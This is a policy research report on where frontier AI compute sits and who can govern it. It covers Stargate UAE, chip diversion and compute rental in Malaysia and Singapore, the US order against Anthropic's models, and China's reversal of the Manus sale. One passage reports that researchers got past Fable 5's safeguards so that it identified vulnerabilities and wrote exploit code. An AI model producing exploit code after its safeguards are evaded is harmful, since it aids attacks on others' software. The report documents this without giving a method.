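The Emirates has authority over the data center because it is on Emirati territory. Emirati police can enter the building, the courts can give orders to the staff, and the government can cut off the power. No other government can physically stop the machines as quickly. But officials who seize the hardware may find only encrypted data, as with servers under data localization laws.

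The United States has authority over the American companies that operate the cluster. International law allows a government to regulate its own companies abroad, so Congress could pass a law, without Emirati permission, requiring Oracle and OpenAI to keep records of training runs in Abu Dhabi or to lock out a dangerous customer. The United States would lose most of this authority if G42 took over the operation.

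Export controls also give the United States some power over G42 itself, because they still apply after the chips are exported and cover both resale to another country and transfers inside the Emirates. This power is greatest before the chips arrive. Afterwards, American officials can punish violations or withhold the next shipment, which is still a serious threat because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

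OpenAI's authority comes from its contract as a customer. It could demand specific locks, background checks and audits, and leave if it didn't get them. A contract can be far more detailed than a law, but only the parties can enforce it, and they can agree to waive a requirement without telling anyone.

Suppose the American government wanted to stop a training run at Stargate UAE and the Emirati government wanted it to continue. If OpenAI and Oracle controlled the software, they could obey an American order within minutes. If G42 had the administrator passwords, it might be able to restart the run on chips it probably owns, and the United States could do little except threaten to cut off future supplies. If the Emirati government wanted to stop the run instead, it could turn off the power, but OpenAI could resume from a saved copy in Texas.

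Either government can therefore interrupt work at this site more easily than it can control what happens to the model. Having two governments that can intervene is useful in an emergency, but in ordinary times each could assume the other is checking the site.

Training models in Abu Dhabi would not free OpenAI from California's SB 53, or from the EU's rules for models it offers in Europe. Hosting compute in the Gulf is more likely to create new security risks than to let an American developer avoid testing.

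### How often American companies run data centers abroad

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2026) tried to measure how much computing power American companies operate outside the United States. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, with existing and planned investment of $360 billion. For each country, they asked an AI search tool about "sovereign compute projects", then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

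Few data centers disclose how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
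| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The main weakness of the estimate is the last row, which covers projects with no identified operator. American companies' share of investment would be 48% if they ran none of these projects and 84% if they ran all of them. The figures for China are probably too low, since Chinese projects are often poorly documented. A dollar also buys different amounts of computing power in different countries, and some of the planned projects may never open.

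The dataset ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals. Epoch estimates that Stargate UAE alone will cost about $38 billion, roughly a tenth of the dataset's total. Including it would raise the American share from 48% to 53% if it were counted as American-operated, but lower that share to 43% if it were counted as G42-operated.

Richardson and colleagues also cite a Synergy Research Group estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies ran 48% of the rest, the United States would have a legal claim over about three-quarters of the total, through territory or the operator's nationality. That share is probably too high, given the missing Chinese data. But it suggests that few countries can put a large AI data center entirely beyond American reach without a non-American operator and non-American chips.

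A legal claim is also different from control. Richardson and colleagues point out that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation, and agreements between the governments. An American company in Abu Dhabi could face an American order that Emirati law forbids it to obey.

### How a host could strengthen safety

The idea of using data center operators to enforce AI rules comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues. The paper proposes that cloud companies secure models and chips, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, check what those customers report about their use, and cut off customers who break the rules. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them. It can use this to estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data.

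A host country could turn this into a legal duty. For example, the Emirates could require a report before any run above 10^26 operations. The first phase of Stargate UAE would take about eight days to finish a run of that size at 30% of its full speed, so the government would have time to ask questions before the run ended. It could then share the report with the EU's AI Office or with a foreign institute that evaluates models.

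A customer could avoid the threshold by splitting the run among several sites, so that each handles only part of it. Operators can also struggle to distinguish training from heavy use of a finished model. Reporting would work better if several host countries used the same threshold and compared their records.

The United States has moved away from this idea since Heim and colleagues wrote about it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal had not taken effect a year later, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that called for those reports. In May 2025, the department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that set security standards for large data centers abroad.

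The closest thing in the Gulf to Heim's proposal is a voluntary system that G42 is testing, called the Common Operating Picture. It uses cryptography to track the work done on G42's American chips and lets American partners see who is using them. The UAE Embassy says it tracks every workload in real time, and Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, said it could give policymakers "total transparency". The UAE and Helberg have reasons to praise the system, and independent results do not seem to be available.

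The monitoring system is meant to show that nobody is using the chips in violation of export controls, so a developer on the approved list could train a dangerous model without raising any alarm. But a system that can already measure each customer's work could probably also flag unusually large training runs, and the Emirates could build on it to add safety reporting.

Inspectors could check these records against the number of chips in the building and the electricity it used. They could also test whether an outsider can get into the server halls and whether staff can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval. The Emirates has accepted foreign checks on its soil before. American customs officers inspect travelers at Abu Dhabi's airport under American law before they fly to the United States. The Emirates also agreed not to enrich uranium in its 2009 nuclear agreement with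 the United States, and international inspectors monitor its reactors.

Security standards may be the easiest of these measures for a host to adopt, because they protect the developer's property as well as the public. The CSIS researchers toured a data center used by G42 and Microsoft, whose representatives said it met typical American commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but a tour is a weak test. They also questioned whether commercial standards in either country would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

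The Emirates has a strong incentive to protect its chips from China, because it could lose its place on the American list if it fails to. It has no similar incentive to report training runs, and strict reporting rules might send the next project to Saudi Arabia. The Gulf states could reduce that risk by agreeing on a common minimum standard.

### How hosting could weaken safety

In August 2026 the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, published *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, which lists the main risks for the United States as theft or sabotage, legal demands from the host government, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. It is an opening paper for a series, with funding from Google.org. It does not estimate how likely any of these risks is, but treats them as reasons to be selective about what is hosted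 where.

Theft of model weights is the clearest danger for other countries, because nobody can take stolen weights back. The danger depends partly on the site's purpose. A center that serves customers holds models the developer has already released, while one used for research may also hold unreleased models and the code for making better ones. Keeping research in the United States would therefore protect the most valuable secrets, but a finished model running in Abu Dhabi could still be dangerous if stolen. Forbidden users can also get access to chips through smuggling or remote rental.

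If a host government's law lets it demand access, it may not need to steal anything. At Stargate UAE, the official responsible for national security also controls G42, the company building the site, so G42 would be unlikely to resist such a demand. The UAE also has a history of digital surveillance. CSIS cites Wired's reporting that the Emirati government and the firm DarkMatter spied on journalists and activists, and notes that G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019.

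OpenAI could reduce this risk by keeping the encryption keys outside the country and letting only its own staff handle the weights. It is not publicly known whether it does. The Emirates would also be taking a large gamble, because if the United States found out, it could cut off the supply of chips the campus depends on.

Dependence could give the host influence without any theft or formal demand. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between governments and foreign mining or oil companies. Before a company builds a mine, the government has to offer good terms to attract it. Once the company has spent the money, it can't move the mine, so the government can ask for more.

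Epoch assumes that each 100-megawatt building takes about a year and a half to build, so a developer that wanted to leave Abu Dhabi might need at least that long to replace the capacity, unless it had spare capacity elsewhere. During that time, the host could press it for cheaper services, access to better models or political favors in Washington. The host could also demand inspections that the developer had previously refused.

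Unlike the ore in a mine, though, AI chips become outdated within a few years, and the Emirates needs American permission to get new ones. It has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, some of it in Stargate sites there. For now the Emirates probably depends on the United States more than OpenAI depends on Abu Dhabi. That could change if a large share of frontier computing moved to the Gulf or if good chips became available from another country.

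### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli strikes that had begun in February. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power cuts, and the fire suppression systems also caused water damage, according to Brookings. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

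In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked by Iran.

The UAE is rethinking the campus, according to six unnamed people in a Reuters story (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). It will probably build a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with extra protection. Officials are considering missile and drone interceptors, underground halls, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish how close they were to a final plan, and G42 said work was progressing as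 planned.

A drone strike that destroys a data center doesn't release a dangerous model, so the immediate harm is mostly lost service. How the Emirates responds could matter more for safety. Running the same model at ten sites instead of one would give thieves more places to try and inspectors more places to visit. Moving data centers underground to protect them from missiles would also hide them from the satellites that Epoch and other outside groups use to estimate a country's computing power, so the rest of the world would have to rely more on reports and inspections to know what is there.

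### What Gulf states promised in the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the Emirates and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia was not among the first signatories. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models and reduce reliance on rivals such as China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join later that month, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

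Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), based on a State Department release, reports that the signatories agreed on a common way to identify what needs protection. The two categories are sensitive technology, including software and knowledge that would give a hostile country a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The declaration calls on governments to strengthen enforcement of their own rules against undue access to these assets. It also proposes five working groups, on policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience.

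The declaration's most immediate effect for Singapore, which has a busy port, may be closer cooperation on where chips go. For the Emirates and Qatar, it adds diplomatic backing to security measures that the United States already wanted. If the working groups treat model weights as sensitive technology, the declaration could also make the weights harder to steal, which would benefit safety.

But the declaration covers supply chain security, not model safety. Its reported terms don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, disclose a large training run or report an accident. A signatory could fully secure its data centers against China without knowing what its customers were training in them. The proposed group on security and resilience could take up inspections and reporting, but the governments would first have to agree that approved customers, as well as thieves, can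 pose a danger.

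## Chip transit and rented compute in Southeast Asia: a test of weak enforcement

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips mainly to limit China's military and intelligence capabilities, but a safety rule for large training runs would depend on the same information as these export controls: which chips entered a country, who owns them and who uses them. If Malaysian officials can't find out where a shipment of Nvidia servers went, they also can't tell an inspector who is training a model on them. The chip trade through Malaysia and Singapore is therefore a test of how well rule-taking countries keep track of compute.

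### Malaysia's and Singapore's place in the chip trade

Malaysia has become one of Asia's main locations for data centers, many of them in Johor, the state next to Singapore. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the industry since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. The government had approved 117 projects by November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). In March 2025, Taiwan exported $2.4 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, about 15 times as much as a year earlier. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that Malaysia's imports of AI processors over one quarter equaled about an eighth of Nvidia's revenue.

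In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia reports sales by billing address and doesn't have to disclose where the hardware ends up, so its accounts can't show how much compute a country hosts.

### How many controlled chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that chips equivalent in computing power to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had entered China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. The estimate covers all routes into China, not only those through Southeast Asia.

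Epoch combined two calculations. For the first, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false claims and undetected diversion. Its central assumption was that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, but it considered rates from 10% to 80%. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal, by a plausible range of sales for each, which gave 700,000.

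Two earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, some of them older and weaker than the H100. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Middle estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Known cases, extrapolated to the whole resale market | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
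| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | CNAS figure for 2024, projected forward | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Blend of alleged diversions and resale market | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but they don't independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed several of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Two cases make up about 90% of Epoch's list of allegations, and neither had led to a conviction when Epoch published.

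In the larger case, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through an intermediary that sent them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically trace $510 million of servers to China, but they allege that most of what the intermediary ordered went there. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at its sites. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

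Shipping records show much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. Either public records capture very little of the trade or the large allegations overstate it. C4ADS thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

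Customs statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's middle estimate for all routes. Some of the gap may be innocent, because customs agencies often disagree about the origin of goods that pass through a third port. Not every server contains AI chips, either.

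### Why Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips legally in another country instead of smuggling them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew the compute would help train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial rental remained lawful.

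News reports often blur this distinction. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with data to build AI models in data centers there, and the Malaysian government began checking whether a Chinese company was getting around American controls, according to Fortune (2025). If the company was only renting compute, it probably broke neither country's law. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have also been spending billions of dollars on data centers across Southeast Asia. Shah and Feldman worry mainly about theft, because American and Chinese companies now lease space in the same buildings. They give no example of such a theft, and a developer can avoid the risk by renting a whole building.

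Congress tried to restrict compute rental through the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cover access over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it seems to have stalled. Two senators had introduced their own version in December 2025, arguing that existing law doesn't explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). A milder House bill in June 2026 would have let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

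The administration then acted without a new law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

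The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American rules use to classify chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 30% of full speed, they would take about eight and a half months to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and seven years to reach 10^26. A Chinese startup can still rent a small cluster, but a frontier developer can't do a full training run unless its host gets a licence. Linked data centers count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

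A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective over time. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) says the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. If that continued for two years, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many, and 760 H100s could reach it in less than 11 months.

BIS regulates the supply of a chip according to who will later rent it, which fits more easily into existing law than redefining rental as an export would have. The rule is legally weaker on chips that were already abroad, and Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about earlier rentals contestable. The courts may have to decide how far the Commerce Department's powers reach. According to Mayer Brown (2026), by June 2026 an Anthropic customer was suing over a Commerce directive that restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model, arguing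 in part that the directive exceeded the department's authority.

The rule identifies Chinese customers with the same headquarters test as the controls on chip sales. That test may be hard to apply to companies that relocate, such as Manus, a Chinese-founded developer that moved to Singapore. But the rule also removed an export classification for AI model weights, which was part of the unenforced Biden-era rule on data centers abroad. Removing it weakens safety, given the risk that weights will be stolen.

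### What Malaysia and Singapore did

In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten regulation, according to Fortune (2025). On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Traders had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry relied on a clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list, so it didn't need new legislation.

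The permit rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It doesn't require data centers to report who uses the chips that stay, so it addresses smuggling but not rented compute.

Singapore's government said in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it would not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around them. In February 2025 its prosecutors instead used domestic fraud law to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The home affairs minister said the servers, worth about $390 million and possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia, and that investigators didn't yet know whether that was their final destination. Singapore's police also opened an investigation into Megaspeed.

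Fraud charges let Singapore punish chip diversion without enforcing American law, which would be awkward because China is its largest trading partner. But the charges apply only if somebody lied, so they don't cover a company that openly rents computing power to a Chinese customer.

Both countries need American chips, and that dependence became more obvious in November 2026. Even before the new US rule came out, banks had stopped about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The rule named Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and required licences for advanced chips sent there. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).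 Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. Singapore was listed even though it had signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chain security a day before the Commerce Department issued the rule.

Malaysia responded quickly. Johari Abdul Ghani, the current trade minister, said data centers should comply with the US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington what the licensing rules meant for data centers that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). A deputy minister promised a review of chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Johari then told parliament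 that officials lacked proper records of who the chip customers were, and that Malaysia had asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 1 December 2026).

### Haven policy or limited capacity

Malaysia could gain from weak enforcement, since strict checks might have driven away tenants and investors. But for most of this period American law also allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia, so there was no stricter rule to undercut. Malaysia mainly offered them land, power and a location near Singapore. Smuggling is a better test of weak enforcement, and the government introduced a permit rule to address it 16 months before Washington put the country on its list.

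Johari's request for the importers' names also looks more like a sign of limited capacity than of a haven policy, because a government that wanted to protect smugglers would be better off not knowing. Officials in Washington had trouble tracking the chips too. Supermicro is an American company, and the United States dropped a proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers. *Courting the “compute neutrals”* mentions a Republican senator who urged the Trump administration to help Malaysia crack down on smuggling networks.

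Still, the lack of records was partly a choice. Malaysia approved 117 data center projects and could have required each one to disclose its chips and tenants as a condition of approval. Low priority probably explains the missing records as much as low capacity does. That is even more likely in Singapore, where police and customs officers are among the most capable in the region but the government saw no duty to apply American law.

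The right remedy depends on whether enforcement is weak because the government lacks the will or the capacity. Threats can change a government's priorities, but they can't provide a customs database. The new licences should help with both problems, because exporters will have to tell the Commerce Department where chips are going, and the department could pass that information to Malaysia. If Malaysian officials receive it and still bring no cases, lack of capacity will be a much less plausible explanation.

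### How much frontier training could run on this compute

Epoch's middle estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI compute, comparable to what xAI had at the time. Rented compute is harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. That total includes rental abroad, chips made in China and legal imports, so smuggled and rented compute together must come to less than 14% of the world's total, or less than 24% at the top of the range.

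If developers spread frontier training in proportion to compute, between 3% and 14% of it could run on chips that Chinese companies smuggled or rented abroad. The leading American developers have little need for either source. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The share is much larger for Chinese developers. Epoch's middle estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, while CNAS estimated that they provided around 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Smuggling and rental may both shrink now, because the November rule restricts rental and the United States has been willing since January 2026 to consider licences for direct sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

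A small share of the world's compute can still be enough to train one dangerous model. The 50,000 processors that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites would match the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. In a single cluster, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 18 days. But buyers in China's resale market often get only a few hundred chips at a time, too few to be of much use for a run that size. A rented data center comes with thousands of chips already connected, so rental was probably the more useful source for frontier training. Neither Malaysia's permit rule nor Singapore's fraud cases restricted it.

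The November rule does cover rental, but like the chip monitoring in Abu Dhabi, it targets forbidden customers rather than dangerous training runs.

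## Moving developers and researchers: Austria's offer to Anthropic and Manus's move to Singapore

A country that attracts a data center may have little say over the models inside it. Attracting the developer would bring in the people who decide how to test a model and when to release it. In June 2026 Austria suggested that the EU try to attract Anthropic, a leading American developer, but the company did not move. Manus, a startup founded in China, moved to Singapore, yet the Chinese government still forced it to undo its sale to Meta.

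### The order that cut off Anthropic's newest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending their software. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check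 users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order could reach people inside the United States because American export law covers "deemed exports". If a company in California gives a foreign employee access to controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied only Anthropic's users an ability that was widely available.

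Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, responded on 15 June that Europe was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

### What Austria offered

In late June the Austrian government released a letter to Virkkunen in which Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalization, asked the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" within its borders. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) quotes his offer of legal certainty, market access, capital and values that suited the company. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that Pröll didn't explain how the move would work and conceded that people would doubt it was possible.

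Pröll is not reported to have offered Anthropic any exemption from the EU's AI Act, so Austria does not appear to have been acting as a haven, which would have offered looser rules. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that he praised the company for putting safety before speed and said Europe would set it free. His best argument was predictability. Anthropic had just lost its newest products within hours because of a letter that gave no explanation. The EU's rules, though stricter on paper, set out what a developer must do and how officials can punish it.

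Even a host country with strict rules could weaken safety, because governments would have less power to stop a dangerous release if developers could escape their orders by moving. The June order was clumsy, but it was a rare case of a government making a frontier developer withdraw a model because of a security concern. The EU could make up for that lost power only if its AI Office were able and willing to act as quickly, and the office did not yet have its enforcement powers when Pröll wrote.

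The offer was also too big for Austria to make alone. Austria has 9 million people, a small market and no large AI computing cluster, so Pröll was in effect asking the whole EU to make the offer.

On 30 June, two days after news of the letter broke, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including through deemed exports (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cybersecurity News, 2026). The letter probably had little influence on this decision, because the department had already let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

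During those weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious ways to get around those safeguards. It also committed staff and computing power to joint research.

The EU had much less influence over the company. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but on 1 July the European Commission said the agency did not yet have access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Two weeks later, an Anthropic employee told a European Parliament committee that the company would keep cooperating with the US government on a more predictable framework for its customers. The committee had asked for the head of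 public policy, and some members were annoyed that someone else came, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Nothing in the hearing suggested that Anthropic was considering a move.

### How China reached a company that had left

In 2022 the Chinese entrepreneur Xiao Hong founded a company in Beijing whose engineers built the first version of Manus, an AI agent (a program that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out). According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, Xiao's group set up a Singapore company around 2023 and launched Manus in March 2025. The American venture capital firm Benchmark then led a $75 million investment in Manus. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, and by December it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced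 that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

Manus may have moved to Singapore to make it easier to get American investment and Nvidia chips, according to *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026). American law largely bars investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury was reportedly investigating Benchmark's investment. There is no sign that Manus moved to avoid safety rules. Gordon also notes that TikTok and the fashion company Shein had moved to Singapore without escaping political pressure.

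On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred the two cofounders from leaving China. On 27 April the state planning agency announced that it was prohibiting the acquisition and ordering the parties to undo it. The announcement, which Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) summarized in one sentence, gave no reasons.

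On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but Chinese law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the order referred to the "Manus project" instead of the Singapore company's shares. Chambers infers that officials treated the sale as an indirect investment in China because the research began there and the team came from there. Chinese law makes these decisions final, so the parties couldn't appeal.

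Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) suggests why officials relied on investment law. China's list of controlled technologies doesn't specifically mention AI agents or language models, and its export controls don't give officials the power to reverse a completed sale.

China can enforce such an order much more easily when the founders still have personal ties to the country, such as family, or the buyer has suppliers or customers there. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese advertisers spent about $18 billion on them in 2024, roughly a tenth of the company's revenue.

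By April, Manus employees had already joined Meta and investors had received their money, but the parties undid the deal. In August a group of former investors bought the company back for $2 billion. Manus's largest shareholder before the sale was American, but Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was operating independently under its founding team by September.

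Singapore's government said nothing in public until July, when minister Chee Hong Tat said China's decision had not broken local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States (Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026)). Singapore had Manus's headquarters and many of its staff but played no visible part in deciding who would own the company.

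Morgan Lewis warns that claims like China's can reinforce American ones. If China can reverse the sale of a company in Singapore, American officials have a reason to treat that company as Chinese and restrict investment in it. A company that moves to satisfy one government may therefore have problems in both countries.

China has since made leaving harder. It has told leading AI startups not to accept American capital without clearance, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* says the Manus decision and new rules on outward investment could expose companies in any sector to similar reviews. Gordon expects some founders to respond by starting their companies abroad, before they build anything in China that the government could claim.

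China used its power over Manus to keep technology and talent, and the order did not address the product's safety. A government that cared about safety rules could use the same power to make a departing developer follow them.

### What ties a frontier developer to a place

Manus was unusually easy to move. It had about a hundred employees and no foundation model of its own, so it didn't need a large training cluster. A frontier developer needs much more, and small countries can supply only some of it.

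| What the developer needs | Can a small country supply it? |
|---|---|
| A legal home with reliable courts | Yes |
| Electricity for a large cluster | A few can, such as the UAE |
| Advanced AI chips | Only with American permission |
| Tens of billions of dollars in capital | Only a few very rich states |
| Experienced researchers | It can offer visas and high pay, but rarely a large local pool of experts |
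| Customers | Few, though the developer can sell to other countries from anywhere |
| Permission to take models and know-how abroad | No, because this depends on the developer's current home government |

The UAE comes closest to having the whole list, yet OpenAI chose it as the site for a data center, not for its headquarters.

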